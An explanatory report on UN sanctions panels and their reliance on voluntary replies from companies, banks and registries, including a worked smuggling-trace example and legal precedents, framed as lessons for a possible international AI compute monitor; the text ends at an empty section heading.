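# UN sanctions panels' reliance on voluntary answers from companies, banks and registries, and what binding duties would give an AI monitor

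## What are UN sanctions panels, and why do they write to companies?

The United Nations Security Council appoints small teams of independent experts, called sanctions panels, to find out who is breaking its sanctions. Each panel covers one set of sanctions, such as those on Yemen or Libya. Some have other formal names, such as "group of experts" or "monitoring group", but do much the same job. Private companies and the offices that register ships and firms hold much of the evidence the panels need, so the panels write to them and ask for it.

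### Regimes, committees and panels

Article 41 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Security Council enforce its decisions through a variety of measures, and sanctions are among the most common, according to the United Nations' *Sanctions and other committees*. A sanctions regime is the set of such measures the Council adopts for one country, conflict or armed movement. The regime on Haiti has the usual three parts, an arms embargo, a travel ban and an asset freeze, according to *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Other regimes also restrict ordinary trade. The one against Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group in Somalia, also bans charcoal exports and imports of components for improvised bombs, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee*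 (2026) notes.

An arms embargo can apply to some buyers in a country and not others. The Security Council lifted its arms embargo on the Central African Republic's government in 2024 but kept the one on armed groups there, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends sanctions against Central African Republic armed groups* (2026). The same rifles can therefore be legal or illegal to supply, depending on who receives them. To prove a breach, an investigator has to identify the final buyer as well as the goods.

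The Council sets up a sanctions committee for each regime, and all 15 Council members sit on it. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, counted 14 such committees in June 2024. A committee keeps the list of people and companies under sanctions and monitors whether states comply, but its members are diplomats in New York, far from the borders and ports where breaches happen. By the 1990s it was fairly clear that they could not monitor compliance alone. In 1995 the Council created a commission to investigate arms reaching Rwanda and recommended that it consist of five to ten "impartial and internationally respected persons". Four years later Robert Fowler, who chaired the committee on Angola, proposed two expert panels to trace the weapons, oil, diamonds and money of the rebel group UNITA. The Council merged them into one panel, which published a report in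 March 2000 accusing private companies and sitting heads of state by name. Later panels followed the same model.

The Council decides how big a panel is, what it does and how long it lasts. Panels are small. The one on Yemen had four members until November 2026, when the Council asked for six, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026). Kapoor writes that the UN hires panel experts as consultants, usually on one-year contracts with no paid leave or medical insurance, and that they may not take instructions from any government. The short contracts are supposed to protect their independence, though specialists have complained that the conditions put good candidates off.

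A panel's term is also typically a year, and the Council can renew it repeatedly. A 2026 resolution on Libya, reprinted in the Tractatenblad (the Dutch government's treaty series), traces the panel there back to 2011 through a series of extensions. Some extensions are very short. Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council extended the Sudan regime by one month in September 2026 and by two more in October, while its members argued over an American proposal to widen the arms embargo to the whole country.

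Panel members gather information on how states apply the sanctions, investigate alleged breaches, suggest people and companies for the sanctions list, and recommend improvements to the rules. They report to the committee or to the Council. Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes* lists mid-term reports, final reports and confidential monthly updates. The group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, must give the Council a mid-term report by 30 December 2026 and a final one by 15 June 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026). The work can be dangerous, and two members of that group were murdered along with four Congolese companions in March 2017, according to the same dispatch.

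The reports can name violators directly. The Libya panel's latest covers October 2024 to February 2026. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the panel found continuous breaches of the arms embargo, named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among the states responsible, and held three individuals personally responsible. Only the committee or the Council can add a name to the sanctions list, and either may ignore the panel's recommendation.

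### The panels at work in late 2026

At least seven country panels have terms that run past early December 2026. The Libya panel's term comes from the United Nations' *The situation in Libya* (2026).

| Regime | Latest resolution | Panel's term ends | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 2830, October 2026 | 11 January 2027 | Xinhua |
| DR Congo | 2825, June 2026 | 1 August 2027 | Xinhua |
| Libya | 2819, April 2026 | 15 August 2027 | United Nations |
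| Central African Republic | 2827, July 2026 | 31 August 2027 | Xinhua |
| Haiti | 2831, October 2026 | mid-November 2027 | Xinhua |
| Yemen | 2837, November 2026 | 15 December 2027 | Xinhua |
| Somalia (Al-Shabaab) | 2839, November 2026 | 31 December 2027 | Xinhua |

The South Sudan sanctions, which have had a panel since 2015, came up for renewal at the end of May 2026, and the Council renewed them (Lasuba, 2026, *Analyst says UN sanctions to push for security sector reforms*). Kapoor's count of nine expert bodies in June 2024 includes a monitoring team that serves two committees, one for the Taliban and one for Islamic State and Al-Qaida.

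Mali, North Korea and Iran are missing from the table because of vetoes. Renewing a panel takes a substantive vote, so any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the sanctions on Mali, a case that Kapoor cites, which also ended the Mali panel. In 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of the North Korea panel, which ended that April. In *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, a blog post sharply critical of both governments, Kenyon (2026) points out that the North Korea panel's last report had documented Russia's own breaches of the sanctions.

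Council members disagree about whether the old Iran panel has been revived. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal that brings back suspended UN sanctions, and in their view it brought back the panel too. China and Russia hold that the sanctions have expired. The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, reports that in April the two apparently rejected the experts whom UN staff had proposed, and the panel could not start work. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension that had 11 votes in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that, because of the dispute,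 the Council had still not agreed in August on who would lead its committees that year.

Clément (2025), in *United Nations expert panels*, calls the panels the Security Council's "eyes and ears" and finds that they have become fewer and less well funded over the past decade. This matters for anyone who would copy the model, because a panel has little power to obtain evidence and little assurance that it will continue to exist.

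### One engine, six files

The following case, in which all firms and figures are invented, shows what a panel is looking for when it writes to a company. A factory makes small piston engines that suit both crop-spraying drones and attack drones. An armed group that holds a stretch of coast in a distant country wants one of these engines, but the Security Council has forbidden anyone to supply the group with weapons or their components.

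The manufacturer stamps serial number 4471 on the engine and records in its ledger the sale of twelve engines, weighing 60 kilograms and costing $15,000 each, to a dealer called Larkfield Trading for use in farming. Larkfield is not on any sanctions list, and the sale is lawful. The ledger shows only the engine's first buyer.

Larkfield resells one engine and hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for other people's goods. The forwarder's file holds the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo, which lists the sender, the receiver, the ports and the goods. This one lists the goods as "pump parts, one crate, 68 kg" and the receiver as Delta Farm Supply, in a port well up the coast from the armed group. It includes no serial number and no mention of an engine.

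The bill does give the ship's name. Merchant ships sail under a country's flag, and that country's registry (sometimes run by a private contractor) keeps a file on who owns each one. The owner here is Palmero Shipping, a company with one ship and no other business. One-ship companies are common in the trade because they limit the owner's liability.

Shipowners commonly buy cover against war risks, and before a ship enters waters that insurers class as dangerous, the owner normally has to notify the insurer and may have to pay extra. The insurer's policy file for Palmero contains such a notice, for a call at a port that the armed group controls. The bill of lading doesn't list this stop. But ships also carry flour and fuel to such ports, and nobody at the insurer knows what was in the crate.

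Larkfield's bank keeps the payment message, which is the instruction one bank sends another to move funds. It includes the payer, the payee, the amount and often an invoice number. A company called Harbour General, not Delta Farm Supply, paid the $31,000 for the crate. Businesses settle each other's bills for many reasons, so a clerk at the bank would probably not find the payment suspicious.

Harbour General also appears in a company registry, the public office that records a company's existence, its directors and sometimes its owners. Its only director, whom witnesses have described to the panel as a buyer for the armed group, also directs Palmero Shipping. The list of directors does not, by itself, connect him to any engine.

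None of the six files is enough to establish the breach alone, but together they come close. A crate of about the right weight for one engine left Larkfield under an unremarkable description, on a ship that made an undeclared call at the group's port. The ship's owner and the company that paid share a director who apparently buys for the group. The price was about double what the manufacturer charged, which nobody could notice without both the ledger and the payment message. The case is still an inference, because the document that would tie engine 4471 to that crate is Larkfield's own invoice, and Larkfield has more reason than anyone else to leave a letter unanswered.

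A real panel might well start at the far end of this trail, with a serial number on the engine of a wrecked drone. It would write to the manufacturer and learn of Larkfield from the reply. It would then need Larkfield, or another source, to identify the forwarder, and the forwarder to identify the ship. So a missing reply can leave the panel without a document and without the name of the next party to ask. If each of the six record-holders had an 80% chance of answering, independently of the rest, the panel would collect the full set only about 26% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself six times). Independence is a simplification, and a panel can sometimes fill a gap with ship-tracking data or a witness, but needing more replies still makes a full set less likely.

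Panels also ask governments for this information, and a United Nations (2023) fact sheet mentions close work with the international bodies for aviation, shipping, customs and police. But a government does not usually hold a forwarder's bill of lading or an insurer's policy file. It may also have its own reasons for saying little, as the five states in the Libya report might. Official statistics can become unavailable too. Kenyon recounts that the North Korea panel's last report noted that Russia had stopped releasing trade data in April 2022, which made Russian trade with North Korea much harder to assess. When public figures are missing, private paperwork is often the best record left.

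Panels have no subpoena power, as Kapoor notes, so they can only ask for these files. An AI monitor, a possible international body that would check compliance with an agreement on AI, would need similar records from firms that sell AI chips (the processors that train and run large AI models), operate data centres or rent out computing power. It would face the same problem unless the law required those firms to answer. How much could the monitor learn under such a duty, and what would it still be unable to see?

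## Why can't a panel compel a company to answer?

Larkfield Trading, the dealer in the invented engine case, would not break any UN rule by ignoring a panel's letter. Security Council decisions bind states, and a company normally has to obey only the law of the countries where it does business. The Council could order every state to make its companies answer panels, but it has not done so, and in its resolutions it mostly just asks for help.

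### How a Council decision reaches a company

The relevant articles of the UN Charter place duties on member states and don't mention banks, shipowners or dealers. In Article 25, member states agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of armed force, including sanctions, and call on members to apply them. Under Article 48, all members, or the ones the Council picks, carry out its decisions directly and through the international agencies they belong to.

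A Security Council decision usually affects a company indirectly, through national law. Resolution 1807 (2008), on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, required all states to immediately freeze the funds of anyone the Council's sanctions committee lists, according to the UN Digital Library. That obliges governments, and a government then typically needs a law or regulation telling its banks to freeze the accounts. A bank that still pays out breaks national law, and a national court can punish it. If the government never passes the rule, the state breaches the UN Charter, but the bank may have done nothing illegal.

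A duty to answer panels could work in the same way. The Council would decide that states shall require answers, each state would write this into its law, and Larkfield would risk a penalty at home if it refused to answer. But the Council has not made that decision for panels, and a panel can't make it for itself. Kapoor explains that panels are subsidiary organs under Article 29 of the Charter, which lets the Council set up whatever bodies it needs for its work. Panels have only the powers the Council gives them, and it has not given them the power to issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or testify, with a penalty for refusal.

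### Urging, demanding and deciding

Panels get a cooperation clause instead, a paragraph of a resolution in which the Security Council asks states and others to help them. The April 2026 resolution on Libya, number 2819, has two, which the Tractatenblad reprints in full. In paragraph 26 the Council "urges" all states, UN bodies and "other interested parties" to cooperate fully with the panel, in particular by supplying any information they have on how states and others are applying the sanctions. In paragraph 27 it "calls upon" all parties and all states to give the panel unhindered and immediate access to people, documents and sites. The Council used much the same wording in resolutions 2509 (2020) and 2644 (2022), so the mild verbs are probably deliberate.

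The Council uses even milder language for banks. In paragraph 17 of the 2026 resolution, it "calls upon" states to give the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's state investment fund, information about its frozen assets, but only "encourages" banks to do so. In the same paragraph, it "requests" support from states for an audit of those assets, "encourages" support from banks, and adds a reminder about the confidentiality of banking data. Diplomats negotiate these texts word by word, so the use of different verbs for states and banks in a single sentence is probably deliberate.

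The table lists the verbs roughly from weakest to strongest. All the examples come from resolution 2819 except the last, which is from resolution 1807.

| Verb | What the Council wants | From whom | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages | Information on frozen Libyan assets | Banks | None |
| Requests | Support for an audit of those assets | States | None, unless the context shows otherwise |
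| Urges | Information for the Libya panel | States, UN bodies, "other interested parties" | None, though the appeal is a strong one |
| Calls upon | Access to people, documents and sites | All parties and all states | Usually none, but the context can make it binding on states |
| Demands | Full compliance with the Libya arms embargo | States | Binding here, because the embargo is already an obligation |
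| Decides that states "shall" | Asset freezes and advance notice of arms shipments | States | Binding under Article 25 |

The verb is strong evidence of whether the Council meant a resolution to bind, but it isn't conclusive. In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), the International Court of Justice repeated a test from its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. Under that test, whether a resolution binds is determined from its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help. The 1971 opinion treated a paragraph that opens with "calls upon" as binding.

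A lawyer could use that case to argue that states have a legal duty to open their files to the Libya panel. The Council adopted the whole resolution under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace and allows binding measures. The argument looks weak, though, because the Council wrote "decides" in other paragraphs where it plainly wanted a legal effect, such as the one extending the panel's term. Even if the argument succeeded, the duty would bind only states, and a company could stay silent until its own government passed a law.

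The Council can be much firmer about information when it wants to be. In resolution 1807 it decided that all states shall tell the committee in advance about any shipment of arms to the DR Congo, and about any military assistance, advice or training. Several later resolutions on the same country cover the individuals and entities a panel most needs to hear from, but in them the Council only "encourages" states to ensure that those within their jurisdiction cooperate with the group of experts. Working through states is the right way to reach a company, because a state can punish a refusal, but a state that does nothing in response to this encouragement breaks no obligation.

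### Could the Council go further?

The Council has sometimes addressed people who do not represent any state, and the International Court of Justice has considered the legal effect of such language. In February 2008 the leaders of Kosovo, then under UN administration, declared independence from Serbia. The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. The answer depended partly on whether a 1999 Council resolution had forbidden its signatories from declaring independence.

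The International Court of Justice concluded that the Security Council had not barred the people who declared Kosovo's independence from doing so, but it did not rule that the Council lacks the power to bind such people. It noted that the Council had made demands on actors other than states fairly often. In a 1998 resolution, for example, the Council demanded that Kosovo's Albanian leaders cooperate fully with an international verification mission. In the Court's view, whether a resolution binds someone depends on whom the Council intended to bind, which judges must determine case by case.

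Under that test, the Libya clauses would almost certainly not bind Larkfield. The 1999 resolution demanded that "all concerned" cooperate with a war crimes tribunal, and the Court found this phrase somewhat general compared with earlier resolutions that had named the Kosovo Albanian leadership. "Other interested parties" is no more precise and is used with a weaker verb. A resolution that named companies and used "decides" would be a harder case. The opinion gives some support to the view that it would bind them directly, but the Court was considering political leaders and armed groups in a conflict, who are very different from a dealer in farm engines. The Court also didn't explain who would enforce such a duty.

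The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) provides a more practical precedent. The Security Council created it in 1993, also under Chapter VII. In January 1997, during the case against Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the tribunal sent subpoenas for documents to Croatia and its defence minister. Croatia objected that the tribunal had power over individuals, not states. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, China was the only government to take Croatia's side. Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand were among the governments that filed opinions supporting compulsory orders.

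The appeals judges unanimously quashed both subpoenas, according to the ICTY's summary. They reasoned that the tribunal could not subpoena a state, because a subpoena carries a threat of punishment and the tribunal had no means of punishing states. It could still give states binding orders, which its statute required every UN member to obey, an obligation based on Chapter VII and Article 25 of the Charter. Officials acting for their state were immune from both subpoenas and orders, so the tribunal had to deal with the state itself.

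The ICTY judges held that private individuals had no such protection. The tribunal could subpoena them to testify or hand over documents, and hold them in contempt if they refused. It would normally work through the national authorities, which could apply their own penalties, but it could write to a person directly if national law allowed it or the state was obstructing the case. So the Council has already created one body that could compel private people, including people in countries that had no part in the war.

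A panel could not simply borrow the tribunal's reasoning, because the judges tied these powers to the job of running criminal trials. They also distinguished their own rulings on whether a state had cooperated from the findings of fact-finding bodies, which may be authoritative but are not judicial. They required any order to a state for documents to identify specific documents, explain why they mattered, avoid an undue burden and allow enough time. Under the same conditions, a panel could probably demand Larkfield's invoice for the crate of "pump parts", but probably not every record of Larkfield's dealings with Harbour General, the company that paid for the crate. Early in an inquiry, a panel often knows too little to make the narrower request. The judges did allow a requester who honestly could not give a document's title, date or author to identify it in another way.

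Enforcement against states was also fairly mild. The tribunal could formally find that a state had failed to cooperate and report the failure to the Council, as it had done five times by the date of the ruling. The Council usually responded with a statement from its president.

The investigation into the murder of Rafiq Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, is closer to a panel's work because a commission of inquiry ran it, not a court. A bomb in Beirut killed Hariri and 22 others on 14 February 2005. In April the Council asked all states and all parties to cooperate fully with the new commission. The commission later reported that Syria had cooperated "in form but not in substance" and that several Syrian officials had given false or inaccurate information.

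The Council then moved from a request to an order in less than seven months. In *Resolution 1636 (2005)*, adopted on 31 October, the UN Security Council decided that Syria must detain the officials and other people whom the commission suspected and "must cooperate with the Commission fully and unconditionally". The commission could also choose where and how to interview Syrian officials. According to a United Nations press release (2005), the vote was unanimous and the resolution rested on Chapter VII.

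The UN Security Council placed a narrower duty on other states, deciding that they must cooperate with international investigations into the suspects' assets and financial transactions, including by sharing financial information. This is close to a binding duty to produce bank records, although the state, not the bank, would hand them over. But the duty applied only "in accordance with applicable law", which a government could read as permission to follow its own bank secrecy rules.

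Resolution 1636 shows that states can be bound to cooperate with a body that isn't a court. It is less clear whether this is a realistic model for panels. The resolution came after a notorious assassination, Lebanon had asked for help, and the commission investigating it had already documented Syria's evasions. A panel seeking a freight forwarder's file on one crate is unlikely to get the same attention. An order to cooperate also can't guarantee honest answers, and Syrian officials had already given false ones.

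### The case against giving panels the power

Governments object to outsiders giving orders on their territory. Kapoor reports that some states have refused to work with panels because they see the inquiries as meddling in their internal affairs. Article 2(7) of the Charter protects matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction from UN intervention, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Blaškić judges relied on that exception when Croatia invoked its national security. Sovereignty is therefore a weak legal objection to a Chapter VII order, but it is still politically powerful, since governments that now tolerate panels might turn against them if panels could compel their companies to answer.

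The objections about fairness to companies are harder to answer. Ricart (2008), in *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work*, argues that panels do partly judicial work without the safeguards that should go with it. A person or company that a panel accuses can face a travel ban or an asset freeze, or lose access to banks. Yet the Angola panel, whose 2000 report became the model for later ones, spent only four paragraphs explaining its methods and standards of evidence. Its rule was to use only information that more than one source confirmed, but critics still objected to its work. The panel relied heavily on videotaped interviews with defectors from the rebel group UNITA, and Human Rights Watch complained that it had not arranged a full transcript of more than 15 hours of footage. A former member of another panel said that the Angola panel had left out references to Zambia for political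 reasons.

Methods have improved since then, but not evenly. The body that followed up the Angola report promised to put allegations to the people concerned and let them reply. Kapoor finds that panels still don't consistently offer this chance and that their standards of evidence vary. A panel may also name a company it is investigating, drop the inquiry for lack of evidence and never clear the company in a later report. At least some panels reportedly store information in unsophisticated systems, which would worry a bank that had to hand over its customers' records.

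Compelled answers could also be used in a criminal case. Dutch authorities prosecuted a timber trader, Guus Kouwenhoven, for breaking a UN arms embargo, and Kapoor cites a panel's report among the sources that led to the investigation. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute barred anyone from forcing an accused person to testify against himself. A panel with subpoena power would need a similar rule, or prosecutors could use it to get around the protections their own courts require.

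These problems stem from the lack of a judge. At the tribunal, a judge had to decide whether a request was relevant and specific enough before issuing an order, and someone accused of contempt had a right to a fair hearing. If a panel of four or six consultants could issue its own orders, Larkfield would have nobody independent to complain to.

These are good arguments against letting panels issue subpoenas themselves, but weaker ones against compulsion of any kind, because the investigator and the person who signs the order can be different people. A panel could apply to a court in the company's own country, which would hear objections, protect trade secrets and punish a refusal. Ricart's remedy is better procedure, not less investigation. The present system can also harm companies, since a panel that can't get the records may have to accuse a firm on the basis of a partial file. If the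 panel had Larkfield's invoice, for example, it might find that engine 4471 went to a farmer.

A panel with the power to compel answers could still seek voluntary cooperation. Kapoor describes diplomacy as a large part of a panel's work, and routinely threatening people would damage it. The ICTY judges had the same worry and recommended that investigators ask first and use binding orders only when necessary.

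A system built on national courts is weakest when a state refuses to cooperate. A government that helped arrange an illegal shipment is unlikely to want its judges to make the seller hand over the documents. The panel could then only report the refusal to the Council, as the tribunal did.

### Is the Charter to blame?

A panel can't compel a company to answer mainly because the Security Council has chosen to "urge" cooperation in its resolutions rather than require it. The Charter allows the Council to order states to make their companies answer, subject to whatever safeguards it likes. The Council has already required states to report arms shipments and share financial information, and it has created a tribunal that could subpoena private individuals. There is real doubt only about whether the Charter permits a resolution that binds companies directly, with no national law in between.

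The Charter's voting rules make that choice hard to change. A resolution to give panels compulsory powers would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Two of the five would not let the Iran panel's experts take up their posts in 2026, so they are unlikely to agree to give panels more power over companies. An AI monitor with its own treaty could avoid the veto. It would still need national laws to compel a chip vendor or data-centre operator to answer, and the treaty would have to oblige its members to pass them.

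## How is a request made, and what can a panel do about silence?

A panel normally begins with an information request, a letter asking for records or an explanation by a certain date. If no answer comes, the panel can ask a government or another firm, buy tracking data, tell its sanctions committee, or publicly report that the firm did not reply. These substitutes are fairly good at showing where a ship or aircraft went, but much worse at showing what it carried and who paid.

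### From draft to file

Panels have worked out many of their procedures for themselves. In 2006 a Security Council working group remarked that their methods had developed through "a system of trial and error" (LeBrun and Rigual, *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*, 2016). The UN Panel of Experts on Libya describes its methods in detail in the annexes to its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024), though other panels may well work differently.

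Suppose the Libya panel wants to know what a cargo plane took to Benghazi. The annexes list the papers it expects from the operator, including the cargo manifest, the air waybill (the air-freight equivalent of a bill of lading), the flight plan, the technical logbook and the weight and balance report. The weight and balance report can expose a false manifest. If the plane took off several tonnes heavier than its declared cargo would explain, it was probably carrying something undeclared.

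Letters to a government usually go to its permanent mission, the office it keeps at the UN in New York. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya logs its letters to companies separately, and its rule is to directly contact anyone it may accuse, except in unusual circumstances. No government may decide, without the company's knowledge, how far the company will cooperate. The company can still choose to answer through its lawyer or its government. Sending the letter through the mission might give it more official weight, but the government could then delay it and would learn what the panel was investigating.

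Before it publishes an allegation, the panel normally sends a different kind of letter, which offers the accused an "opportunity to reply". It may skip this letter if there is credible evidence that a warning would, for example, endanger a source or prompt the accused to move assets. The panel might therefore ask Larkfield, the dealer in the engine case, for its invoice early on but never offer it a chance to reply, if there were credible evidence that Larkfield would empty its accounts.

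Each request has a reply date. For the 2024 report, the latest was 24 October, and the panel allowed an extra week. The report went to the committee on 12 November and came out as a UN document in December. An answer that arrived in late November could still have helped the investigation, but it would have been too late for the report. The panel's log has one column for replies and another for letters "awaiting reply", so a slow company looks the same as one that has decided never to answer.

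Chasing a reply can take up much of a panel's year. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's latest final report, *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026), the panel applied to the Libyan authorities for visas on 4 April 2025, as soon as it had been formed, and heard nothing. It applied again on 22 August and got the visas on 7 October. The experts reached Tripoli in mid-November, more than seven months after they first asked. Panel members told LeBrun and Rigual that recruitment uses up the start of a one-year term and sometimes leaves only seven or eight months for investigation, nearly all of which would be lost to a delay this long.

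If a panel's term ends before an answer comes, the next panel has to follow up. The Libya log restarts its count each term. It lists one letter to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs that was unanswered when a term ended in November 2023, and one answered letter to the same firm in the next term. It doesn't show whether the two letters concerned the same matter. Panel members interviewed by LeBrun and Rigual said that departing experts passed on little to their successors, and almost all of them wanted handovers in person. Until shortly before the study, experts had to be in New York to add anything to the shared database. Its replacement allowed remote access but was still mainly a place to store files.

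A company can therefore gain by waiting. The experts who wrote to it may leave, and their successors may have other priorities. If the Council does not renew the panel, as happened with North Korea in 2024, nobody is left to follow up on the request.

### After the deadline

The next step is to ask a government. The company's home state may be able to order it to answer, and may hold customs or registry files. For a ship, the panel can ask the flag state. The sanctions committee can also write to governments. According to a fact sheet from the UN Security Council 1737 Committee (2010), which oversaw the Iran sanctions, the committee could send questions to every state involved in an incident, including those whose citizens or ships had moved banned goods. But it only "encouraged" states to answer promptly.

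How well this works depends heavily on the state. Between November 2023 and October 2024, Belgium answered all five of the Libya panel's letters, while Jordan answered none of its four. Experts told LeBrun and Rigual that governments sometimes ignored tracing requests, which ask where a weapon went after it left the factory. A registry can also strike a ship off its list, and the panel may then not know which country to ask next. Griffiths, the coordinator of the North Korea panel, told a US congressional committee in *Written Statement* (2019) that the panel had recommended that flag states report every ship they deregister.

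Tracking data does not depend on the suspect's cooperation. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya uses commercial shipping and aviation databases, and satellite images that the UN buys from private firms. In the engine case, such data might well show the ship's undeclared call at the armed group's port, which would make up for a missing reply from the insurer. Records of how deep a ship sits in the water can also suggest that it loaded or unloaded something, but they can't show that the crate of "pump parts" held engine 4471.

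People who expect to be tracked also try to avoid it. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and Griffiths described crews that sent false signals or took on another vessel's identity. Some owners had tricked the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, into issuing new identity numbers for their ships. Aircraft operators can ask some tracking websites to hide their flights, and the Libya panel found at least one case in which someone had used a fake operating certificate to justify the request.

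Panels can't always buy the data they need or use it properly. Experts complained to LeBrun and Rigual that they could not spend their budgets on access to information or install specialist software on their own computers. Brewer and Nephew, in *Improving Implementation of UN Security Council Sanctions Resolutions* (2017), proposed a special fund for needs such as database subscriptions. They found that experts often turned to their home governments for help, which made the panels look less independent. The North Korea panel's computer systems were too old for even basic analysis, according to 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024).

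Another firm may have a copy of the missing record. A payment normally passes through at least two banks, and the sender, carrier and receiver of a cargo may each keep a bill of lading. The companies in the Libya panel's log include shipyards, boatbuilders, banks, a ship charterer and a marine surveyor. Receiving a letter does not mean a company did something wrong. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 answered both letters it received.

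Second copies can greatly improve a panel's chance of collecting every record it needs. In the engine case, the panel had only about a 26% chance of collecting all six records. If each record had a second holder who was also 80% likely to answer, independently of the first, the chance of getting any one record would rise to 96%, and the chance of getting all six to about 78%. The real gain would be smaller, because some records have only one holder and two firms in the same smuggling network would probably both stay silent. A copy also repeats any false information in the original, so if Larkfield gave its forwarder a false invoice, the forwarder can only pass on the false one.

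The panel can also report the failure to its committee. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya lists this as a possible step in its human rights investigations. That panel often writes to its committee. It sent 17 letters with updates or analysis in the period covered by its 2024 report and 50 in the next, according to its 2026 report. The committee can put pressure on the company's government that a few consultants can't. But committees normally act by consensus, so a member that wants to protect the company can block a response.

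Former members of the North Korea panel have said that a committee may do little. Former coordinator Eric Penton-Voak accused Russia and China of sabotaging the panel's investigations, according to NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*. In NK News' *UN Panel of Experts*, former members gave a wide range of reasons why their findings did not lead to new names on the sanctions list. If the committee often fails to act on evidence of a breach, it is unlikely to do much about an unanswered letter.

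The last option is publicity. According to NK News, the North Korea panel recorded in a public report that the German freight forwarder Müller + Partner had not responded to several inquiries about its role in transporting sanctioned goods. Germany was chairing the North Korea sanctions committee at the time, which must have made the firm's silence more embarrassing for the government. Experts told LeBrun and Rigual that some companies changed their behaviour after panels named them as possible violators, and that some transport firms lost their licences. This suggests that companies have reason to fear a panel's report, but those firms were named over possible breaches. Being named only for not replying is a much weaker threat, and it comes too late to help the investigation.

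### Is silence a sign of guilt?

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya treats silence from airlines as evidence. Its 2024 annexes list 14 signs that a flight may be carrying illicit cargo, such as unloading at night, a stop at a military airbase and hidden tracking signals. Another is that the operator gives "limited, inaccurate or no information" when asked, which the panel considers "indicative of covert or illicit activity". The panel needs several signs before it takes an interest in an aircraft or reports a breach, so an unanswered letter alone is not enough.

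Silence is weaker evidence of wrongdoing when innocent firms often fail to reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel thinks there is a 20% chance that an airline is smuggling. If 60% of smugglers and 40% of innocent airlines ignore letters, an unanswered letter raises that chance only to about 27%. If just 5% of innocent airlines ignored letters, it would raise the chance to 75%.

Judging by the panel's own log, silence seems to be common among organisations that nobody would suspect of smuggling just for failing to reply. The United States answered none of the five letters the panel sent it. Damen, a large Dutch shipbuilder, and Solstad, a Norwegian operator of offshore vessels, had not replied by the cut-off date. Any of them may have had something to hide, but there are many ordinary reasons for not answering a letter.

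Some parties whose conduct raises serious questions also reply promptly. The Libyan Arab Armed Forces, which control the east of the country, answered all six of the panel's letters and sent a 556-page response to its previous report. The panel still found that the forces had acquired civilian-type ships through private companies and converted them for military use. A panel that relied heavily on silence as a sign of wrongdoing might overlook parties with the means to write long replies.

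These examples are few, and none of them is an airline. The inference is stronger for airlines, because aviation rules require them to keep many of the documents the panel wants, so an honest operator could find them fairly easily. Even so, the indicator combines three kinds of behaviour that deserve different weights. An inaccurate answer is the strongest evidence, because the panel can show that a waybill is false by checking it against other records, whereas a missing answer gives it nothing to check.

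The panel is sensible to require several signs, but some of them overlap. The list also includes the lack of a company website. An airline with two planes may have no website and nobody to answer letters from the UN, so counting both against it would partly count its size twice. Ricart's concern about fairness also applies, because the airline could suffer for declining to do something that no law requires.

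A penalty for not answering would make silence more informative. Most innocent firms would presumably reply to avoid it, so those that still refused would look more suspicious. Smugglers would notice this too, and some would send false answers instead.

### What panel members said about cooperation

Two small studies from 2015 and 2016 asked people in the sanctions system what made their work difficult. In one, LeBrun and Rigual interviewed 17 panel experts and 11 others, including four UN staff, for the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva. When the experts chose the most pressing of five problems, recruitment came first and impediments to investigations came a close second. These impediments included unanswered information requests and governments that kept experts out of certain areas.

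The experts also rated their experience from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They gave the lowest scores to freedom of movement, which covered cooperation by the country under sanctions, and to how states responded to findings, though neither average fell below 2. Several said governments' help often depended on whether the inquiry was likely to make them look good. Most of this evidence is about governments, so it is of little use for judging how companies behave.

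Brewer and Nephew's Columbia University study draws on interviews with 15 people: six committee members, three UN staff and six panel members. Brewer, a former member of the Iran panel, asked each of them about practical difficulties. The panel members wanted training in subjects such as shipping documents and financial investigation, better laboratory support and money for individual projects. The study does not list unanswered letters among the complaints. Firms may have answered these experts more often than one would expect, or the experts may have stopped seeing silence as a problem anyone could fix. LeBrun and Rigual's interviews give some support to the second explanation, because their interviewees found poor cooperation from countries under sanctions frustrating but normal.

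The Council itself asked states to report within 60 days on how they were carrying out each Iran resolution. According to Brewer and Nephew, fewer than half had done so by January 2016, when those sanctions ended.

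## How often are the letters answered?

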